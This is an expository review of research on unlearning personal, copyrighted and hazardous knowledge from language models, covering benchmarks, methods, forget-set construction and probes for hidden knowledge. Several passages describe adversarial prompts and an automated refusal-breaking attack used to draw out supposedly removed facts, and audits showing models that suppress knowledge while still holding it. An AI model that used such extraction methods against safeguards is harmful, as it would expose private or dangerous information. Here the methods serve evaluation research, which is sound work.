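# Removing knowledge from a language model when only its outputs show what it knows

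## What unlearning does and what "removed" can mean

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. The material may be a copyrighted book, technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, or details of a private person's life, which data-protection law sometimes obliges companies to erase. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a private person who finds that a language model can reveal some of their personal information and asks for its removal. They can list the details they want removed, but they can't see which of those the model learned in training or what else it learned about them. Whoever carries out the removal often can't see this either, because most developers who release a model openly don't release its training text. Without that text, the natural way to find out what the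 model has learned about the person is to ask it questions.

### Why there is no record to delete

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, typically billions of numbers, determine how it assigns those probabilities. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a piece of text, measures the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The algorithm repeats this over trillions of tokens without storing the text as a separate record in the network.

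Suppose the training text included the sentence "Anna Weber grew up in Graz". The trained network then tends to give "Graz" a high probability after a phrase such as "Anna Weber's home town is". Many weights together produce that tendency, and the same weights help to produce predictions about other people, other towns and English grammar. The network has no separate record for Anna Weber that could be deleted like a row in a database. Kim and colleagues describe its knowledge as latent and distributed, which makes even the extent of that knowledge hard to inspect.

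Going back to the training documents is of limited help because a single fact may come from many of them. Anna Weber's home town might appear in a newspaper profile, on a conference page and in three copies of the same encyclopedia entry. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare finding every source of a fact to searching for a needle in a haystack.

### The ideal: a model trained without the data

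The cleanest remedy would be to remove the unwanted text from the training data and retrain from scratch. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) formalises this. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget, $D_r$ everything else, and $A$ the training procedure. The original model is $A(D)$, and the ideal result is $A(D_r)$, a *reference model* trained in the same way but without $D_f$. Exact unlearning must produce a model statistically identical to the reference model, while approximate unlearning requires only similar behaviour.

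Almost all work on unlearning in language models uses approximate methods, because retraining costs too much. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call retraining impractical, especially when removal requests keep arriving. People outside the company that trained the model couldn't retrain it even if they could afford to, because they don't have $D$ and so can't assemble $D_r$.

Researchers therefore compare approximate methods on benchmarks. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

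- TOFU: Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, train a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then set the task of removing some of those authors.
- WMDP: Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, use multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.
- RWKU: Jin and colleagues name 200 famous people as targets and supply no text to forget and no text to retain.
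- MUSE: Lee and colleagues score the removal of the Harry Potter books or of BBC news articles on six criteria, from verbatim recall to the effect of repeated requests.

TOFU makes it easy to train a reference model because the authors in its dataset are fictional. A base model has no prior knowledge of them, so a short round of training on only the retained authors produces the comparison model that a real request lacks. But TOFU doesn't address the difficulty in Anna Weber's case. Maini and colleagues say that a real removal involves two challenges, finding a forget set and then executing the unlearning, and that TOFU addresses only the second because it supplies the complete forget set. RWKU comes closest to a private person's request, although its targets are celebrities.

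### The objective and five methods

An unlearning method usually works on two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what to remove, and the *retain set* contains examples that keep the rest of the model's abilities intact. Xu and colleagues give the standard objective, in which $\theta$ stands for the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(x;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\right]$$

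The retain term is normally the ordinary training loss. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, that loss is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

which is small when the model finds the answer probable and grows without limit as the answer becomes improbable. In its simplest form, unlearning raises this loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. The methods differ mostly in how they do the raising.

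Gradient ascent reverses training by moving the weights at each step in the direction that increases the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone soon wrecks the model. Its general performance falls to zero and its output turns to gibberish. The updates do not weaken once an answer has become improbable, so the weights keep drifting.

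Gradient difference adds the retain set by minimizing $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$, where $L$ is the average loss over a set. Each update pushes the model away from the unwanted answers while training it to keep the others. In the TOFU experiments, this did better than gradient ascent alone, but general performance still fell.

Negative preference optimization borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. It minimizes

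$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{start}}(a \mid q)},$$

where $r$ compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the starting model and $\beta$ is an adjustable constant. (Zhang and colleagues call the starting model the "reference model", a name that most unlearning papers reserve for the model trained without the data.) The resulting update equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, a factor that begins at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. Zhang and colleagues report the first reasonable results on TOFU for forgetting half of the data, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

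Refusal training replaces the answers to questions in the forget set with refusals. Maini and colleagues replaced each answer with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and trained on the retain set as usual. *CiPO* (2026) describes a variant that marks the refusal as preferred and the true answer as rejected. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that learning a new response template does not eliminate the original knowledge.

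Representation misdirection acts on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than on its output probabilities. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the method as pushing the states for forget-set text towards a random direction, scaled by a constant, while keeping the states for retain-set text close to those of the original model. Later layers then receive noise instead of usable information when the model processes forget-set text.

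Li and colleagues tested a closely related method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which replaces the random direction with one computed from the difference between the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given subject. On a model with seven billion weights, CUT lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The losses were concentrated in related subjects, namely introductory virology and computer security.

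All five methods need example text, so someone first has to turn a request like "forget Anna Weber" into a forget set.

### Five meanings of "removed"

When a paper or a company reports that a model no longer has some piece of knowledge, the claim can mean any of five things. From weak to strong:

1. The model does not state the fact in reply to an ordinary question.
2. No prompt that the testers tried draws the fact out.
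3. The testers cannot read the fact from the model's internal states.
4. Brief further training does not bring the fact back.
5. Nobody can tell the model from a reference model.

Most benchmarks first test whether the model fails to answer an ordinary question correctly, typically by measuring how much its answer overlaps with the true one. A model that refuses every question passes this test. Jin and colleagues went further and wrote nine types of adversarial prompt, including role play, reversed questions, and text that forces the reply to start cooperatively. Unlearned models revealed more in response to these prompts and to fill-in-the-blank sentences than to plain questions.

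A claim about how a model responds to prompts is supported only for the prompts someone has tried. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack that searches for text that will break a model's refusal. It extracted answers from an ordinary model in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning with CUT, the same model produced only gibberish, even after 2,500 steps of the attack. The difference is striking, but the test used only one prompt from each of two subject areas.

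To read a model's internal states, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects information in them. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. After CUT, the probes did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that CUT did more than mask the answers, at least as far as a linear classifier could detect.

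Even so, Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not stop people from retraining the hazardous knowledge into a model whose weights are public. Other unlearning methods have the same problem. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) cites several studies in which further training quickly restored unlearned knowledge, in some cases using a small amount of harmless, unrelated text. When unrelated text restores a fact, some trace of the fact must have survived in the weights, because the text did not contain it.

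*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a model that meets one standard and fails the next. Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly released models that other researchers had unlearned on TOFU with eight methods. Each prompt alluded to one of the invented authors without naming them. For every model, they kept only the prompts to which it did not respond with any part of the author's name. They then used the Jacobian lens to translate the model's middle-layer states into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and checked whether part of the name appeared among the top ten.

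In 85% of the models, the lens found the name more often than in the reference model, and in 73% the excess was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On a scale where 0 is the level of the reference model and 1 that of the original, the median was 0.69. Every model given the simplest form of refusal training exceeded the reference level, with a median of 1.00. These models no longer produced the name, but the lens typically found it as readily as before unlearning. Researchers call this *suppression*, meaning that the training stops the model from expressing the knowledge but doesn't remove it. The results depended heavily on the method. Negative preference optimization had a median of 0.00, although 46% of its models still showed some excess. The main audit looked for names, so it shows that the link to the person survived, but not that each separate fact about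 them did.

The most demanding standard is to match a reference model. That model still gets some answers right by guessing or by inferring from related material, so the unlearned model should be as ignorant as the reference model, but no more so. Maini and colleagues measure the match with a *truth ratio*, which for each question is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one. They compare the distributions of these ratios in the two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which returns a low p-value when two distributions differ. Even when the task was to remove two authors out of 200, none of their four baseline methods reached a p-value of 0.05. A higher value would have shown only that this test on truth ratios failed to distinguish the models.

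A method can also miss this standard by unlearning too aggressively. Lee and colleagues use membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a passage to infer whether the passage was in the training data. A low loss suggests that it was. Aggressive unlearning can push the loss far above the level for text the model never saw, which is just as strong a sign that it was trained on the passage. Only one of the eight algorithms they tested avoided severe leakage. Gradient ascent is likely to fail this way because it raises the loss without limit.

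None of this is available for Anna Weber. Without access to the training data, there is no reference model, so people can state the strongest meaning of "removed" but cannot directly test whether a model meets it.

### The circular test

If the training data is out of reach, the forget set has to come from somewhere else, and the usual source is the model. A difficulty then arises that a better unlearning method would not necessarily cure. It follows from three premises:

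1. The forget set holds only what prompting found.
2. Unlearning acts mainly on what the forget set holds.
3. The final test draws on the same prompting.

The first premise describes how these forget sets are made. Jin and colleagues have the original model write texts about the target, then apply existing unlearning methods to those texts. Kim and colleagues add follow-up questions, because a single query rarely brings out everything. They also limit their definition of knowledge to what the model outputs, counting a fact as memorized if the model reproduces it consistently across repeated samples when prompted. A false claim also counts if the model repeats it consistently, since the model would still disclose it to a user. This definition suits a service that people can reach only through its answers better than it suits a model with public weights, because anyone can probe or retrain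 such a model, and the definition excludes any fact that no prompt brought out.

The second premise is empirical and may hold more for some methods than for others. In a controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues used gradient ascent on a forget set that contained only some of the facts about an author. The model lost the remaining facts about that author no faster than it lost facts about unrelated authors.

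The RWKU test questions show how the third can hold even when an evaluator takes some care. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from each person's Wikipedia page, put them to the model Llama 3 8B, and kept only those it answered correctly. This filter is reasonable because a model cannot forget a fact it never had. But it also discards questions about facts the model holds but did not produce on that occasion, because it does not distinguish them from facts the model lacks.

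Suppose a model readily gives Anna Weber's home town and employer, but has also stored a former address that none of the prompts brings out. The address is then missing from both the forget set and the test, and unlearning barely affects it. The model can get a perfect score on the test while the address remains in its weights, and a better prompt or a little more training might still bring it out.

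This circularity is a bigger problem for private people than for people with Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is a source outside the model, and a specific question based on it may draw out a fact that the model left out when asked openly about the person. The test would then catch the omission. For a private person, the closest substitute is their own list of details, which gives the tester topics to ask about but may leave out the same facts as the model's answers.

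## Building a forget set by asking the model

A *self-generated forget set* comes from prompting the model that will later undergo unlearning. Building one takes up to six steps: naming the target, prompting the model, sampling several answers, asking about what those answers mention, removing invented answers, and deciding when to stop.

Five published procedures make different choices at these steps. The simplest, which Jin and colleagues use with RWKU, has the model write descriptions of the target in a single pass. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, have a model write a textbook on the subject. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, search for prompts whose answers score well on relevance and variety. BiForget, by Xu and colleagues, starts from a list of topics and then turns to harder probing. CONFS (from "confession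 to forget set"), by Kim and colleagues, splits the model's answers into single facts, asks further questions about them and checks whether the answers stay stable.

| Procedure | Who writes the text | Follow-up | Check for invented answers | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | Target model | None | None reported | After one pass |
| Textbook | GPT-4o-mini in the main tests | Outline, then chapters | None reported | After 4,000 chapters |
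| Reveal and Release | Target model | A new prompt search each round | None reported | After a fixed number of rounds |
| BiForget | Target model | Questions on each topic, then harder probing | A probability threshold for some of the text | When variety levels off, then after 2,000 harder probes |
| CONFS | Target model, with GPT-4o restructuring its answers | At most one further question per fact | Five repeated answers per question | After five lists and one round of follow-up |

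### Naming the target

Xu and colleagues distinguish requests to forget a whole domain, such as the Harry Potter universe, from requests to forget particular statements. For particular statements, BiForget has the model rephrase each one without looking for new information, because a model that has unlearned one wording may still answer a reworded question. On TOFU's smallest task, which removes two authors, the rephrased versions brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to the reference model under all five unlearning methods tested. The p-value of the comparison rose from 0.27 to 0.33 for negative preference optimization and from 0.03 to 0.13 for gradient difference. BiForget could rephrase Anna Weber's own list of details in the same way.

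A request to forget a person is closer to a domain request, since nobody can list all the facts in advance. RWKU usually includes a short description to identify the target, for instance that Stephen King is an American author known as the "King of Horror". CONFS gives the model only the name, so that nothing in the answer comes from the prompt. Both choices have drawbacks when the target is a private person. The name Anna Weber alone may bring out facts about several of the many people who share it. A description helps single out the right one, but the model may repeat or embellish it.

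### Prompting and repeated sampling

For refusal training, Jin and colleagues have the model write questions about the target instead of descriptions of it. Xie and colleagues object that a single pass through fixed templates may capture only a narrow part of what the model knows.

The textbook method divides the subject before any writing starts. The pipeline generates ten subfields, then 20 bullet points for each subfield at each of four levels from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. The writer produces five chapters on each bullet point, and the 20,000 longest sentences from the 4,000 chapters become the forget set. When Zhu and colleagues removed the outline, the text became more repetitive on all three subjects they tested. Unlearning then worked less well for biosecurity and Harry Potter but hardly changed for cybersecurity. The method suits a subject with a standard outline,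 but a private life has only loose categories such as education and work, so Anna Weber's former address would come up only if one of those categories happened to lead to it.

Kim and colleagues begin with an open question instead. One version of Llama 2 7B learned about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author in TOFU, through extra training. Using the CONFS prompt, they give the model her name and ask it to recall everything it remembers about her, including less common details, without speculating. They have the model answer five times because it normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a fact missing from one list may appear in another. The lists tend to differ more at a higher *temperature*, a setting that controls how likely the model is to pick improbable tokens. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.7, while Xu and colleagues vary it between 0.6 and 1.2 to get more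 varied text.

Reveal and Release automates the choice of prompt. A small neural network learns to predict how well each candidate instruction will score, and the search uses its predictions to decide which one to try next. The score combines relevance $\tau$ and variety $v$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and a low value of either lowers the combined score. The variety measure, the Vendi score, behaves like a count of distinct texts. It equals 1 if all the texts are the same and approaches the number of texts if they have nothing in common. Each round keeps the output of the best instruction, and the next round rewards text that differs from the texts already in the set.

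Xie and colleagues tried this search on toxic language and coding ability. Relevance can be measured automatically for both, using a classifier to rate toxicity and tests to check code. For toxic language, all three rounds settled on nearly the same instruction, so most of the variety in the resulting 89,497 samples probably came from the many opening texts the model had to respond to. No comparable relevance test exists for a private person. A classifier could check that a text is about Anna Weber, but not whether the model learned the claims in training. A search that rewards variety would therefore also reward made-up claims, which can differ from one another at least as much as remembered ones.

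Having the target model write the text is itself a choice, and Xu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for it. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the training text to forget and $q$ the distribution of the text that replaces it. Let $g(p_f)$ and $g(q)$ be the average gradients they produce, which set the direction in which unlearning moves the weights. If similar texts produce similar gradients, then

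$$\lVert g(q) - g(p_f) \rVert \le L \, W_1(q, p_f),$$

where $L$ is a constant and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The closer the substitute text is to the original, the closer its effect. Xu and colleagues then reason that text from the target model should lie closer to $p_f$ than text from another model, because only the target model trained on the original data. The inequality is standard mathematics, but this last step is an assumption about real models. The bound also concerns averages. If one text in ten thousand mentions Anna Weber's former address, a forget set could lack every such text and still lie very close to $p_f$.

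### Following up

BiForget uses the model's first answer to write better questions. It prompts the model to list central concepts, characters and events, and then prompts it about each one. For Harry Potter, the list includes Lord Voldemort, the Death Eaters and the Elder Wand.

CONFS then splits the lists into single facts and prompts the target model for related ones. Suppose one of the five lists states that Hsiao Yun-Hwa is an author born in Taipei, Taiwan. GPT-4o turns this sentence into triplets of subject, relation and object, one for her occupation and one for her birthplace. The birthplace still combines two facts, so a second call to GPT-4o splits it into a birth city and a birth country. If another list names one of her books, GPT-4o generates publication year as a further relation, and the pipeline prompts the target model for the year. If the model replies UNKNOWN, the pipeline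 stops following up on that fact. GPT-4o then writes a question for each fact. The published forget set for this author includes questions about her birth city, birth country and occupation, with the answers Taipei, Taiwan and author.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm queries the model for at most one further attribute of each fact and does not follow up on the reply, although they call the follow-up recursive. CONFS therefore won't find a fact that emerges only after two or three linked questions.

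After the topic questions, BiForget collects 1,000 samples using the kind of prompts people use to get around a model's refusals. It also has the model write question-and-answer pairs about the subject, with a budget of another 1,000 samples. It keeps the pairs whose least probable tokens still have a fairly high probability, which is a form of membership inference.

To see what this harder probing contributed, Xu and colleagues unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent with and without it. They measured leakage by membership inference, where scores between −5 and 5 count as acceptable. The score was −24.46 without either kind of harder probe and −15.08 with both, so the extra material reduced the leakage but did not bring it into the acceptable range. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the type of prompt and how much from having more text. Gradient ascent on the full set also reduced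 the model's general performance to zero.

Harder probing can also make the model more likely to invent things. Two of the three examples that Xu and colleagues print are melodramatic scenes with a villain who has nothing to do with either the Harry Potter books or biosecurity, and these scenes contain hardly any facts to forget.

### Removing invented answers

Kim and colleagues show that invented answers in a forget set can damage knowledge the model should keep, even though it has nothing to lose by unlearning the answers themselves. They trained Llama 2 7B on ten question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors, along with all the pairs about the other 180 authors. They then applied gradient ascent to five of the ten pairs per author. After 60 steps, the average probability of correct answers about the other 180 authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. When the forget set also contained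 five pairs per author that the model had never seen, this probability fell to 0.412. The extra pairs barely improved forgetting, since the probability of the answers the model was supposed to forget ended at 0.292 instead of 0.312.

A first-order approximation shows where the damage comes from. With known and never-seen pairs in equal numbers, one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on the retained authors by about

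$$\frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{known}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each $g$ is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on one group of pairs. An inner product is large when two such directions agree. Kim and colleagues found that the second term was far larger than the first throughout unlearning. A plausible reading is that the model has no specific tendency to produce an answer it never learned. Making that answer improbable therefore changes whatever general habits made it plausible, such as the way the model completes sentences about any author's birthplace.

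CONFS tries to remove invented answers from the forget set with a consistency check. The target model answers each question five more times, and a separate classifier estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the stored one. The question-answer pair stays in the forget set if the average probability is below 0.7. Suppose the model first gave 1998 as the publication year of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's book. If three of the five new answers clearly give other years, the average is about 0.6 and the pair stays, but a fourth such answer would raise the average to about 0.8 and the pair would be removed.

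Guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next, so the check removes many of them. But it can also remove a true fact that the model produces in only one attempt out of five. That fact is then missing from the forget set, even though a different prompt might bring it out reliably.

### Deciding when to stop

Most of the procedures stop at a number that someone chose in advance, such as 4,000 chapters, three rounds of prompt search or five lists. BiForget is the exception in its first stage. The pipeline converts every text $x_i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$ that represents its meaning and computes the average distance between all pairs:

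$$\text{Dist} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\bigr)$$

It recomputes this average at regular intervals and stops when the average changes by less than 0.001. Xu and colleagues use this rule to balance breadth against computation, and it does limit the amount of text. Their Harry Potter set contains 4,122 chunks of 128 tokens, compared with 8,401 for the original books and 20,806 for the textbook version.

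The rule is much less useful as evidence that the forget set is complete. Suppose the set already holds $n$ texts with an average distance of $D$, and a new text arrives whose average distance from them is $m$. The overall average then changes by

$$\frac{2(m - D)}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 texts, $D = 0.5$ and $m = 0.9$, the change is 0.0008, so a text unlike almost everything before it would not, on its own, keep the process going. If each new text is as far from the old ones as they are from one another, then $m = D$ and the average does not change, even if every new text contains a new fact. Facts can also differ in ways that barely affect the numbers, because two sentences that give different street addresses otherwise mean nearly the same thing.

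At best, a stable average shows that the current prompts have stopped producing new kinds of text. Other prompts might still bring out more. If no prompt touches on where Anna Weber used to live, variety will level off with the address still in the weights. BiForget's second stage shows this problem, because its harder probes start after the topic questions have ended and still improve the leakage score. Judging how much is missing takes different evidence, such as how often the same facts recur across samples.

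### How self-generated sets compare with other text

Jin and colleagues compared two kinds of forget set, descriptions written by the model and text from Wikipedia, using gradient ascent on all the weights. On Llama 3 8B, both removed the target about equally well, with the score for recalling facts about the person falling from 79.6 to 41.9 with the model's text and 41.4 with Wikipedia. The model's text did less damage to related knowledge, where the score fell from 90.7 to 79.0, compared with 68.1 for Wikipedia. On the smaller Phi-3 Mini, the model's text lowered recall from 51.8 to 21.6, while Wikipedia lowered it only to 42.2, but the model's text did slightly more damage to related knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia contains much irrelevant material, while the model's text is closer to what the model has memorized.

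Unlearning with Wikipedia text did better on their membership inference test. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the loss on passages about the target from 226.7 to 1640.9, while unlearning with text the model generated raised it only to 258.6. By this measure, the second model's familiarity with the passages changed little. Part of the difference may arise because raising the loss on Wikipedia articles also raises it on similarly worded passages. A loss as high as 1640.9 is also a sign of tampering.

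Zhu and colleagues used the same textbook procedure with different writers. They unlearned biosecurity knowledge with representation rerouting, which, like representation misdirection, acts on a model's internal states. The table shows each model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Source of the forget set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.5% | 71.0% |
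| Experts (WMDP) | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.4% | 53.1% |

Mistral's own textbook removed slightly more from Mistral than the experts' collection did. Llama 3's textbook was the least effective of the four forget sets on both models, including Llama 3 itself, which suggests that a match between writer and target is not what matters most. Before unlearning, Llama 3 had answered more of the questions correctly than Mistral, so a model can evidently do well on questions about a subject and still write a poor forget set about it. For Harry Potter, the choice of writer made little difference, and all three textbooks brought both models' accuracy close to that of guessing.

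BiForget got better results from Llama 3 8B. With representation misdirection, a forget set that the model wrote itself lowered its biosecurity accuracy from 71.1% to 26.5%, compared with 28.4% for the official WMDP text. Xu and colleagues found that the model's own set also lowered biosecurity accuracy more with two other unlearning methods. On cybersecurity, the official text lowered accuracy more with all three methods. Accuracy fell to 26.3% with the official text and 28.6% with the model's own set under representation misdirection, and the largest gap under any method was 27.1% to 33.9%. They attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, since it answered only 47.2% of those questions correctly before unlearning.

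The contrast between the two biosecurity results suggests that the prompts had limited Llama 3's performance in the textbook test. But the unlearning methods and their settings also differed. For the same model, method and GPT-4o-mini textbook, Zhu and colleagues report 49.2% accuracy after unlearning, while Xu and colleagues report 33.0%. Differences of a few points between forget sets in different papers therefore mean little.

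A fairer comparison holds the amount of forgetting fixed and measures what else the model loses. Xie and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, which started with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) of 7.2. At similar levels of remaining toxicity, perplexity was 7.8 after unlearning with the model's own text and 10.4 with an external dataset. Xie and colleagues also removed the model's ability to recognize people's names in a passage. At equal forgetting, its average score for recognizing other things, such as places and dates, was 0.28 with its own text and 0.23 with external data. These tests concern behaviours and skills, so they don't show whether prompting finds every fact about a person.

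### How much of the knowledge prompting recovers

*Coverage* is the share of the model's knowledge of the target that the forget set contains. Nobody can compute it for biosecurity or for a real person, because nobody has the full list of what the model learned. TOFU supplies such a list. Kim and colleagues used 20 of its authors, with 400 question-and-answer pairs in total. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.99 when asked the original questions, so if a forget set lacks one of these facts, the prompts failed to bring it out.

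Kim and colleagues built forget sets for the 20 authors in several ways and counted each set's matches with the 400 known pairs. Recall is the share of the known pairs that a set contains, and precision is the share of the set's pairs that match a known one.

| Forget set | Pairs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, matched against themselves | 400 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Free recall | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 |
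| RWKU-style prompting | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 |
| CONFS without follow-up or consistency check | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 |
| CONFS with follow-up only | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 |

The best procedure recovered 0.378 of the pairs, against a practical ceiling of 0.983 set by matching errors. Free recall, which uses a single prompt to request as many pairs as possible and suggest categories such as education, awards and family, recovered 0.177. RWKU-style prompting produced ten times as many pairs as the original set but recovered the least, partly because its questions request a summary of an author's writing style or an account of how it evolved, which invites long descriptions rather than specific facts such as a birth date.

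Follow-up questions added only three percentage points of recall. The consistency check mainly improved precision, by removing more than half of the pairs. Recall also rose slightly after the check, probably because of the matching procedure, since the check can't add facts. The check lost reassuringly little, but the model had learned these facts thoroughly and could repeat them. Five rounds of questioning might filter out a detail that a model picked up from one web page.

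The figure of 0.378 depends on a strict matching rule. For each known pair, an embedding model finds the three most similar pairs about the same author in the new forget set. GPT-4o then decides whether any of them expresses the same fact. The attribute and its value must both match, but the wording may differ. For example, one original answer gives an author's full name, Rajeev Majumdar, and his birthplace, Dhaka in Bangladesh. CONFS produced one question with the answer Dhaka and another with the answer Bangladesh. Neither covers the whole original answer, so the original pair counts as missed.

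Kim and colleagues reply that this rule penalizes CONFS for splitting answers into single facts, and they call the result a conservative estimate. They inspected the missed pairs and found that more than half had at least one component in the forget set. This is a fair point, since it means that fewer than a third of the 400 pairs were missing altogether. But a partial match can be weak. Dhaka is the answer to a question about where Majumdar "is located", and in a second example the original answer gives Tehran as an author's birthplace, while the CONFS question is about where he resides. In both cases the forget set contains the right city but not the fact that the author was born there.

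Using GPT-4o to restructure the answers is a practical problem because it means sending claims about a private person to another company. Kim and colleagues found that smaller open models worked nearly as well, with recall of 0.374 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.350 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Better forget sets led to better unlearning on TOFU. Under gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for the 20 authors it was meant to forget fell from 0.979 to 0.374 with the CONFS set and to 0.592 with RWKU-style text. For authors the model was meant to keep, the overlap was 0.847 with CONFS and 0.380 with RWKU-style text. In one example, Kim and colleagues asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's gender identity. Models unlearned with the free-recall and RWKU-style sets still gave the stored answer, that she belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, while the CONFS model replied that her identity was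 unclear. However, the scores average over all 400 pairs, so they do not show whether the facts missing from the forget set became as hard to retrieve as the ones in it.

The advantage nearly disappears with real people. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten RWKU celebrities with Llama 2 7B. Under gradient ascent, the score on ordinary questions about the target fell from 0.521 to 0.065 with RWKU-style text and to 0.060 with CONFS. Under negative preference optimization, it fell to 0.080 with both. Scores on fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions differed by at most 0.005 between the two. Kim and colleagues describe CONFS as consistently better, but they report no measure of random variation for these ten targets, and differences this small could easily be noise.

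Refusal training was the exception, with scores of 0.525 for RWKU-style text and 0.368 for CONFS. This may be because CONFS contains short factual questions like those in the test, so a model trained to refuse them is more likely to refuse the test questions too. For Donald Trump, the CONFS questions cover his birth date and his father's name, while the RWKU-style questions cover topics such as his most significant achievement.

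## Knowledge a model holds but does not produce when asked

The facts that Kim and colleagues' forget sets missed on TOFU were easy to elicit with the exact question. Models fail to produce other facts even when asked directly. For example, a model might repeatedly give a wrong address when asked where Anna Weber used to live, yet still hold information that favours the right one. Since its answers to the question can't show this, researchers have looked for evidence in the model's internal states and in its behaviour when a prompt resembles the text it learned from.

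### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The usual test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and mark the reply, but the result depends on the wording of the question and on how the model picks its tokens. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collect many plausible answers to a question instead, and check whether the model scores the correct ones above the wrong ones. For a question $q$, they define knowledge as

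$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right],$$

where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, $S$ is some way of using the model to score an answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. The model has perfect knowledge of the fact if every pair is the right way round. The full definition also averages over all phrasings of the question.

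The score $S$ is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it also uses the model's hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external score does, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scores six answers in four ways.

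| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Same, adjusted for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
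| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them puts "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K_q$ is 3/8. The third external score comes from showing the model an answer and asking whether it is correct. "Volvo Buses" then moves up to tie with "BMW Group" for the highest score, but a tie does not count. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's state after the question and the answer, and it puts every pair in the right order.

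However, the useful information is in the order of the scores. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, so it would reject all six answers if it were used as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

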